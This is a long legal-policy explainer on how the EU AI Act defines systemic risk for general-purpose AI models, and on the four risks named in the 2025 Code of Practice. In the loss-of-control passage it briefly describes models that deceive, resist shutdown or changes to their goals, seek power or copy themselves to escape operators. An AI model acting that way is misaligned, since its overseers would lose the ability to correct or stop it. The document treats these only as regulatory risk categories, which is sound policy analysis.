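# The AI Act's definition of systemic risk and the four risks named in the EU Code of Practice

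## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and the Code that applies them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build chatbots, coding assistants and other products. Companies that supply the most capable of these models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a term that Article 3(65) defines broadly enough to include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble adds many examples. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice to help these companies comply. The code does not change the legal definition, but its chapter on safety and security names only four risks that every company following it must always assess: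 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Each company also searches for other risks itself and decides whether any it finds are systemic.

The Code's four risks do not cover every example in Recital 110, the paragraph of the Act's preamble that gives examples of systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, cites easier development of chemical or biological weapons, unintended problems of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. Weapons and control have obvious counterparts among the four, but discrimination does not.

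A recital is a numbered paragraph in which EU legislators give their reasons, while an article sets a binding rule. Recitals create no duties, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the law, explains. A company therefore cannot breach Recital 110, but it can breach an article by ignoring a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). The recital is evidence of which risks the legislators thought would meet that definition.

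### Which models fall under the rules

Article 3(63) of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the supplier markets the model, but it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

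The duties fall on the "provider", which is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Providers outside the Union have the same duties once they place a model on the EU market (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply to a company that does not sell its model separately but builds it into an AI system, or uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the Union. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further for its own purposes) becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

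Within this group, Article 51 marks out the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, contains two routes into the class:

- The model has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

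Capabilities are hard to measure, so the legislators added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, a language model's training computation is about six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

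The provider can dispute this by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, according to Commission guidelines summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, under Article 52 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*). Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative.

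A model below the threshold can still be classified as posing systemic risk. The European Commission noted in 2024 that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps). The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when technical progress requires it, for example when better algorithms yield the same capability from less computation. A delegated act lets the Commission supplement or adjust a law within limits set by the legislators, and the European Parliament or the Council can block such an amendment. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

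Article 51 does not require anyone to name a particular harm before the computation threshold applies. A model enters the class because of how capable it is or how great its impact is, and the provider must then identify its systemic risks.

### What providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties. They draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, in the short list of the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, set out in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and, more briefly, in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024):

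- **(a)** Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the purpose is to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- **(b)** Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
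- **(c)** Keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay.
- **(d)** Maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

Point (b) matters most for the comparison with the four named risks, and several of its words broaden the duty. "Possible" means that a provider cannot wait for harm to occur. The provider must also assess the "sources" of a risk, such as a dangerous skill in the model or a weak safeguard around it. Because the duty covers development, it includes risks that arise before release. "Union level" narrows the duty by focusing it on harm at a European scale. Neither point (b) nor the testing duty in point (a) lists any risks, so how much a provider has to examine depends on what "systemic risk" means and, if the provider relies on the code of practice, on the code's procedure for finding such risks.

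Incident reporting also covers harms outside the four named risks. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), concerns AI systems and covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory system could cause an incident of that last kind, although discrimination is not one of the four risks that a signatory must always assess beforehand.

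### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it in a process open to many interested parties, and it came out on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

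The Code of Practice has three chapters, each with its own authors. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. This chapter contains the four named risks, and "the Code" below means this chapter unless another one is named. Signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the text consistently. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

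On 9 September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 companies that had signed all three chapters and one that had signed a single chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias |
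| Signed Safety and Security only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

The list of signatories has become shorter since August 2025, when some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025) in Euronews. The length of the list is a poor measure of how many companies apply the Code, because a signatory without a model in the systemic-risk class has no Article 55 duties. The relevant signatories here are the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

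The Commission let companies opt out of individual chapters of the Code, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, opted out of the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on those subjects. On systemic risk, it has made the same commitment as OpenAI and Google.

Meta rejected the whole Code on 18 July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Under Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, Meta must still assess and mitigate systemic risks for any of its models in the systemic-risk class, and it must find its own way to show that it has done so. Meta did sign a separate European code in July 2026, on identifying AI-generated content (PPC Land, *Meta faces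 3% turnover fines in 5 days*). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is also missing from the September 2026 list.

### When the rules apply

The rules start to apply in stages over several years. Articles 111 and 113 set the main dates, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces both articles in their current form.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose models begin |
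| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over these providers, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into line |

During the first year, providers therefore had duties but did not face fines under the Act. A provider that placed a new model with systemic risk on the market in September 2025 had to assess the model's risks straight away, but Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, did not yet apply. The provider of a model that was already on the market on 1 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

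These dates did not change when the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the main requirements for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category based largely on what a system is for. Those requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law. The delay does not affect the duties on systemic risk, though the similar terms are easy to confuse. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments neither suspend nor defer obligations for general-purpose models. The Omnibus changed how the Commission endorses codes of practice but did not amend Articles 51 and 55.

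Enforcement became possible on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported on the day. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had since made to their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

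## What the Act counts as a systemic risk

The definition of "systemic risk" is a single sentence in Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces in full. It has these parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- Two clauses follow, each beginning with "due to". One refers to the models' reach. The other refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
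- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The July 2026 amendments did not change the sentence, according to a September 2026 copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore be a large risk, and so can a modest harm that is almost certain.

### Specific to high-impact capabilities

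Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Despite the name, the test compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models and does not measure its impact. The reason given in Recital 111 is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

The word "specific" is harder to interpret, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sets out three possible readings. On the narrowest, a risk counts only if weaker models don't pose that kind of risk at all. Very little would then qualify, because older models can also help with cyber attacks, disinformation, discrimination campaigns and bioterrorism.

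On the middle view, the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose an old model gives an attacker a one in a thousand chance of success and a new model gives a one in a hundred chance, and a successful attack would have the same number of victims in either case. Both models pose the same kind of risk, but the level is ten times higher with the new model, and that increase is specific to its capabilities.

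On the widest view, a risk counts if the most advanced models have the capability behind it, even if weaker models have it too. Ordinary text production is such a capability, so the false statements known as hallucinations would count.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the widest view to be the law, but they conclude that the middle view is. The middle view fits the Act's definition of risk as a matter of degree and the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with model capabilities. Their argument against the widest view is that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation. This argument is strong because a computation threshold would be a strange way to detect an ability that nearly every language model has.

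An awkward consequence of the middle view is that a grave risk can fall outside the definition if it is about equally grave in older models. Hallucinations are the clearest case. One comparison that Hacker and colleagues cite found a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its more capable successor, GPT-4. The risk could still be higher in the better model if its errors are more convincing and people act on them more often, but Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road". Although the definition is built around dangerous capabilities, environmental damage fits it more easily than hallucinations do, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water.

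Hacker and colleagues attribute the problem to a drafting mistake. In their view, the Act combines the definition of systemic risk with the choice of which models the duties cover, and so implies that only the most advanced models can cause harm on this scale. They think the Act should define systemic risk by the harm alone and then limit the duties to certain models as a separate policy choice, for example to spare small companies or to give a clear cut-off.

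The comparison in Article 3(64) also depends on when it is made, because newer models soon overtake the most advanced ones. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in an early draft of the same paper, considered reading "most advanced" as something like the current top five in a public ranking. GPT-4o could then drop out of the class within months because competitors had released better models, even if it had as many users and was built into as many other companies' products as before. It might even become more dangerous as its developer moved safety staff to newer models. Hacker and his colleagues preferred a roughly fixed level of capability, partly because a moving one would undermine the computation threshold. A model could cross 10^25 operations and trigger the presumption, but its provider could rebut the presumption at once by showing that the model was not among the leaders.

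The Commission takes the opposite view and rejects a fixed level in its guidelines. In its questions and answers, it describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. Recital 111 partly supports this view because it calls for adjusting the computation threshold as technology changes. But providers can plan for an adjustment by delegated act, which is slow and public, while they would have no such warning with a ranking that changes every few weeks.

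### Whether every systemic risk must affect the market

The two "due to" clauses make the sentence ambiguous. On a strict reading, every systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, caused by either the models' reach or their negative effects on health, rights and the other interests. On a looser reading, only the clause about reach requires a market impact, and serious negative effects on one of the five interests are enough without it.

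Grammar favours the strict reading. Each "due to" must introduce the cause of something, and only the impact on the market fits. It makes little sense to call a risk "due to" negative effects on health, because the risk is the possibility of those effects. The German version, in Ukrow's *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2025), is clearer. Both causes begin with "aufgrund" ("because of") and modify a single verb phrase about having significant effects on the Union market. The German and English texts have equal legal force.

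The surrounding texts give the looser reading some support, but not enough to override the grammar of the definition. Recital 110 never mentions the market. Recital 111 mentions it only as an alternative, since a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market ...". The Commission's questions and answers refer to "large-scale harm" without mentioning the market. But Recital 111 concerns the classification of models, not the definition of a risk, and neither a recital nor an explanatory web page can remove a condition from an article.

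Hacker and colleagues accept that a provider or authority must show a separate market impact, but they read "market" broadly. They see the Union market as a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights as part of its structure, so serious harm to those rights also harms the market. They would prefer the legislators to remove the market condition altogether. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis, the Union's power to harmonise its internal market, but attaches no such condition to its own "systemic risks". The drafters of the AI Act were therefore not required by that legal basis to include one.

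| Reading | What the risk must involve | What comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, with "market" in the economic sense | A significant effect on trade, employment, investment or the like across the Union | An epidemic, a long failure of payment systems, bias that distorts hiring or lending on a large scale |
| Strict, with rights as part of the market | A significant effect on the economy or on the legal order that supports it | Also mass violations of privacy or equal treatment with little measurable cost |
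| Loose | Serious negative effects on any of the five interests | Also harm to health, security or public life with no link to the market |

The readings often lead to the same result, because a disaster that affects millions of people nearly always has economic effects. They differ most over harms such as a manipulated election in one member state or the exposure of intimate data. A provider that wanted to exclude such a risk could argue that nobody has shown an effect on the market, and the strict economic reading would lend that argument some support.

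Other provisions have the same problem. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

### The five interests and the value chain

The list of protected interests is so broad that it rarely excludes a harm. "Society as a whole" covers harms without identifiable victims, such as a loss of trust in news or in court evidence. The environment is not on the list, so damage to it counts only through its effects on health or society. As under Article 55(1)(b), the harm need not have happened yet. It only has to be "reasonably foreseeable".

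The last condition is that the risk can spread along the value chain, which runs from the company that trains a model, through the companies that build it into products, to the people who use them. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread, in contrast to the horizontal spread of content among a platform's users. A fault in a model may carry over to every recruitment tool, tutoring service and customer helpline built on it.

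The spread only has to be possible, so most risks that come from the model itself will qualify. Biological weapons fit less neatly, since a pathogen spreads through people and not through software products. The best answer is that the dangerous assistance spreads, because every product built on the model may offer it. This reading fits the English text better than the German, where the verb is plural and so refers to the spread of the effects rather than the risk.

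### The examples in Recital 110

Recital 110 of the Act begins with an explicitly incomplete list of general harms: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety; negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security; and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

According to the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. They also depend on misuse, how reliable, fair and secure the model is, how autonomously it acts, and what tools it can use. Other factors are new or combined types of input and output (such as text together with images), how the provider releases and distributes the model, and whether users can remove its safeguards. Some of these factors are defects, such as unfairness and unreliability, or business decisions, such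 as the release strategy, rather than capabilities. The recital therefore describes a wider set of causes than the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" suggests.

The third part lists matters that, according to the legislators, "international approaches" have so far picked out for attention, though the recital does not name them. The right-hand column below applies the middle view of "specific", under which the risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.

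| Example in Recital 110 | What the recital mentions | Fit with "specific to high-impact capabilities" |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | Deliberate misuse; unintended problems in keeping a model aligned with what people intend | Good for control; misuse depends on the purpose |
| CBRN | Lower barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons | Good |
| Cyber offence | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, or with running attacks | Good |
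| Interaction and tool use | Control of physical systems; interference with critical infrastructure | Mixed |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves or train other models | Good |
| Bias and discrimination | Harm to individuals, communities or societies | Doubtful |
| Disinformation and privacy | Threats to democratic values and human rights | Doubtful |
| Chain reactions | One event with serious effects on a whole city, field of activity or community | Depends on the cause |

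Hacker and colleagues use CBRN as an example of a risk that meets the Act's requirement of being specific to high-impact capabilities. Older models may give an attacker some help, but the risk still qualifies if the most advanced models give significantly more. The same reasoning applies to cyber offence. Self-replication and loss of control meet the requirement more clearly, because a model that cannot carry out long tasks on its own is unlikely to copy itself to another server or escape its operators' control.

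Tool use is harder to classify because the danger depends on what people connect a model to as well as on its skill. Carey (2025) observes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that a model trained with less than 10^25 operations could pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a larger model might pose none. A modest model that controls a power grid badly could cause a blackout, which would be a serious harm to the Union but not one specific to the most advanced capabilities.

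The doubt is greater for disinformation, discrimination and privacy. Hacker and colleagues note in their early draft that people have already used long-established language models to spread disinformation. They add that language models in general tend to leak personal information, so a systemic-risk class based on that alone would include nearly every general-purpose model. Studies of discrimination have reached different conclusions about whether bias rises or falls as models improve.

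These risks may still qualify because of a model's reach. The most advanced models tend to serve more purposes and be trusted more by their users, so the same fault may do more damage. Hacker and colleagues rely partly on this argument to conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies. But popularity is not a capability. An older model that is free to use may reach more people than the best model on the market, in which case the weaker model poses the greater risk.

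The chain-reaction example describes how harm unfolds rather than what a model can do. It is the closest example to the older, financial meaning of systemic risk, which Carey explains as a failure inside one institution that brings down others connected to it. It is also hard to reconcile with the market condition, because harm to a single city is enough under the recital, while the article requires a significant impact on the whole Union market.

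The recital is evidence of what the legislators had in mind, so even its doubtful examples are a good reason to reject any reading of Article 3(65) that excludes entire kinds of risk. That does not mean every instance qualifies as a systemic risk, because the recital refers to risks that models "could" pose and lists the third group as matters that deserve attention, not as findings.

### Criticism of the definition

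Theodoros Karathanasis, a researcher at a French university chair on AI regulation, has criticised the Act's wording. According to the Chair AI Regulation's summary of his paper, *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Article 3(65) uses unclear and redundant terms, notably "high-impact" and "significant impact". This allows two interpretations and leaves unclear both the source of a risk and the extent of its effect on the internal market. Karathanasis tested the categories in a draft of the Code against five factors: market impact, societal impact, both together, propagation, and dependence on context. The worry is that a provider could admit that a risk is serious but deny that it is "systemic".

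The Act defines "high-impact" by how advanced a capability is. "Significant impact" concerns consequences, and the Act doesn't define it. The two terms are therefore not redundant, though using "impact" in both invites confusion. Providers have the most room to argue about "significant impact" because it is undefined.

Carey objects to more than the drafting, arguing that the Act makes uncertainty about what these models might do a permanent feature of the law instead of resolving it. The definition of high-impact capabilities is "recursive" because it measures models against other models without specifying what level of ability is dangerous. The computation threshold does not help either, since a number of operations doesn't show which harms the law is meant to prevent. The separate "high-risk" category also lacks a general definition, but a company can at least check the lists of what it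 covers.

Carey draws a comparison with EU fishing rules. Legislators regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists thought this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned whether removing the largest fish was wise, which left the law based on doubtful science. The science on AI is even younger, so someone has to decide what counts as a systemic risk before the evidence is available. Carey expects that task to fall largely on the developers, who have the expertise, and expects them to favour risks that they can measure with technical tests, so harm to fundamental rights would tend to get less weight.

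Carey was writing about drafts of the Code, and the final version removed some of the uncertainty by naming four risks. The rest of the criticism still applies to all other risks, for which signatories apply a test taken largely from Article 3(65). The definition has to be somewhat open to cover harms that nobody foresaw in 2024. But it also leaves the conditions for recognising any harm unclear, which mainly helps those who would rather not assess it.

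### Two studies that applied the text in 2024

Before the Code existed, researchers had already tried to turn the definition and the recital into a working list. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the academic literature. They built their search terms partly from Article 3(65) and Recital 110 and tried out two sets of keywords in three databases. In the trial, about 25% of the documents from the better set were relevant, against 13% from the other. Three reviewers then independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and kept 86. From these the team derived 50 sources of risk and 13 categories:

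- control, security and warfare
- democracy, information and power
- discrimination and fundamental rights
- economy and environment
- governance, irreversible change and harms to non-humans

Recital 110 does not spell out several of the categories, including environmental damage, concentration of power and harm to animals. The review lists candidate risks without establishing that they meet the legal test. The team quoted the full definition but worked with a simpler idea, large-scale threats to societies or economies, and searched for writing about AI in general. They did not assess whether each risk was specific to the most advanced models or affected the Union market. They also did not judge how plausible the risks were, and this first version was based on a quick reading of the 86 documents.

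*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the same month, covered only four systemic risks drawn from Recital 110: disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, CBRN, and harmful bias and discrimination. It asked 76 experts how well 27 safety measures would reduce them. Only CBRN appears in the same form among the Code's four, though negative effects on democratic processes overlap with harmful manipulation. The Code's other two risks are cyber offence and loss of control, neither of which is in the survey, so the recital evidently supports more than one selection of four.

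The experts rated measures, not risks, so their answers cannot show which selection is better. About 80% of them came from universities and non-profit organisations and 8% from industry. They were asked to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. On those assumptions, at least 70% agreed that assessing risks before a model's release would be effective in each of the four areas, including bias and discrimination.

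## How the Code treats the four named risks and all others

With only Article 3(65) as a guide, a provider would have to decide whether the definition covers each possible risk. Signatories of the Code skip this decision for the four named risks and follow a set procedure for all others.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4 and describes the procedure in Measure 2.1. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the expert working groups that drafted the chapter, which consists of ten commitments, each with "measures" that spell out what signatories will do.

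### The four definitions

Each definition begins with a sentence that gives the core of the risk.

| Risk | Core of the definition | Main limits in that sentence |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | The model must enable the event |
| Loss of control | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None on the scale of harm |
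| Cyber offence | A model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | The attacks must be both large and sophisticated |
| Harmful manipulation | A model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | The distortion must be strategic and aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" |

Under the CBRN definition, a model can contribute to the risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, for instance by guiding an untrained person through a step that used to need a specialist. It can also contribute by significantly increasing the harm an attacker can achieve, which includes helping people who already have the skills. Both kinds of contribution count at every stage from designing a weapon to using it. The definition also covers accidents, so a laboratory mistake can qualify even if nobody meant any harm.

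The word "significantly" comes after "This includes", and the Code's glossary defines "including" and its grammatical variations as introducing a non-exhaustive minimum set. "Significantly" is therefore not a threshold, and a model that lowers the barriers only a little may still pose the specified risk. A signatory whose tests show that its model gives attackers almost no help must still assess the CBRN risk and report it as low.

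For cyber offence, the main limits, that attacks be large-scale and sophisticated, are in the core sentence of the definition, so the glossary does not weaken them. They exclude a skilled break-in at one small firm, which is not large-scale, and a flood of crude scam emails, which is not sophisticated. The definition then gives examples: finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them, using them in operations and scaling up attacks. A model that let one person run a complex attack against thousands of companies at once would clearly fall within the definition.

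The definition of harmful manipulation has the most limits of the four. The distortion must be "strategic", which implies that someone is pursuing an aim, so a model that misleads people through ordinary errors would not qualify. It must also work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A fraudster who uses a model to deceive one pensioner is outside the definition too, unless the same method works on a large population. The Code particularly emphasises conversations over several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights only as things that such manipulation could undermine, so a model that ranks women's job applications lower is outside the definition because it harms a fundamental right without manipulating anyone.

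Loss of control is the broadest of the four risks. Its definition does not require a malicious actor or large-scale harm. The word "reliably" in the definition sets a high standard, since a model that obeys a shutdown command most of the time is not under reliable control. Possible causes include misalignment with what people intend, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. Recital 110 lists self-replication as a separate example, but the Code treats it only as another possible cause of loss of control.

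The drafters derived the four named risks from the same lists of risk types, characteristics and sources that signatories use to look for other risks. They also took account of the "international approaches" mentioned in Recital 110. Earlier drafts named more risks. Signatories cannot reopen the drafters' choice of these four.

### How signatories look for other risks

Under the second of Measure 2.1's two points, signatories "will identify" the specified systemic risks, with no conditions attached. A signatory cannot argue at this stage that its model is too weak in biology or too well safeguarded to pose such a risk.

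Point (1) contains the search for those further risks, which has three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic.
2. It analyses their relevant characteristics, such as their nature and their sources.
3. It uses this analysis to identify the risks that are systemic.

The list starts from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five interests in Article 3(65). The signatory must consider general evidence not tied to a particular model, which it can gather from research literature, incident databases, forecasts, or interviews with experts and the public. It must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

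Data on how people use a model can reveal risks that tests before release would miss. At a Signatory Taskforce meeting in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways of using such data in systemic risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The Code's preamble adds a precautionary principle, under which signatories should project current rates of adoption and technical progress forward when identifying systemic risks. A risk that is modest today may therefore belong on the list of systemic risks if many more people will soon use the model.

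Appendix 1.1 also gives examples of risks within the five types. Many restate the general harms in Recital 110, while the recital's more technical examples appear elsewhere in the Code.

| Example in Recital 110 | Where the Code covers it |
|---|---|
| Major accidents | Appendix 1.1 |
| Disruption of critical sectors | Appendix 1.1, which adds infrastructure |
| Democratic processes and economic security | Appendix 1.1 |
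| Discrimination and privacy | Appendix 1.1 |
| Illegal or false content | Appendix 1.1, which adds violent, hateful and radicalising content |
| CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control | Appendix 1.4, as specified risks |
| Self-replication | Appendix 1.4, as a possible cause of loss of control |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Appendix 1.3, as capabilities that can be sources of risk |
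| Chain reactions | Appendix 1.2, as a characteristic that can make a risk systemic |

Appendix 1.1 goes further than the recital. It names public mental health, freedom of expression, the environment, the welfare of non-humans, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made or shared without consent. Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk, mentions some of the unlisted risks again, including discriminatory bias and a tendency to produce misinformation.

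Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their list. The Code uses "will" for commitments throughout, so a signatory cannot ignore the examples. But drawing upon an example doesn't require including it, so a signatory could consider one and leave it out. It would need a good reason, because the test at this stage is only whether the risk *could* stem from the model and be systemic. The provider of a popular chatbot, for example, would struggle to argue that its model could not pose a risk to privacy.

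The final Code requires signatories to look for risks to fundamental rights, but lets them decide whether any they find are systemic. In March 2025, representatives of the institutions that had negotiated the AI Act complained in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that assessing such risks had become "entirely voluntary" in an earlier draft.

### Deciding whether a risk is systemic

Appendix 1.2 divides the characteristics of a systemic risk into "essential" and "contributing" ones. The three essential ones repeat conditions in Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

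The drafters probably meant all three to be necessary, although the appendix does not explicitly say so. It introduces them as considerations that inform identification and does not join them with "and". But "essential" would mean little if a risk could be systemic without one of them, and the contrast with "contributing" supports the same reading. On this reading, a signatory can decide that a risk is not systemic if it lacks any one of the three.

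The list also affects two of the disputes about Article 3(65). The first is whether a risk must affect the Union market or whether, on the looser reading, serious harm to health or rights is enough. The list includes an effect on the market and doesn't offer such harm as an alternative. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, updated in July 2026, also mention the market in their short version of the definition. The second dispute is whether the risk or its effects must spread, which the English text of Article 3(65) leaves open. The Code refers to the impact, which is closer to the German version.

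However, each item on the list applies "pursuant to" the Act. If a court adopted the looser reading of Article 3(65), signatories would have to read the appendix in the same way. The glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, and the Code's preamble directs signatories to resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith in light of Article 3(65).

In practice, the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities will probably exclude more risks than the definition's other requirements. The drafters called it the "core component" of the definition in a statement that Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wanted the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They were mainly concerned about the number of companies covered, because they had written the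 chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and expected hundreds of models to pass the computation threshold within a few years. Limiting the duties this way would also reduce the number of risks that each provider has to assess.

The six contributing characteristics describe what tends to make a risk worse:

- It grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only in the most capable models.
- It grows with the model's reach.
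- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code gives signatories no formula for weighing the six contributing characteristics. A risk with all six would presumably still not qualify as systemic if it lacked an essential characteristic. Article 3(65) treats reach as one possible cause of a significant market impact, while the Code treats it only as a contributing characteristic. A signatory can still use a model's reach as evidence of its effect on the market.

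A signatory does not need outside approval before acting on the result. The Code also sets no standard of proof, so it does not settle what a signatory should do when there is little evidence on one characteristic. The precautionary principle in the preamble favours treating such a risk as systemic, but it is a guide to interpreting the commitments, not a separate commitment.

### What follows once a risk is identified

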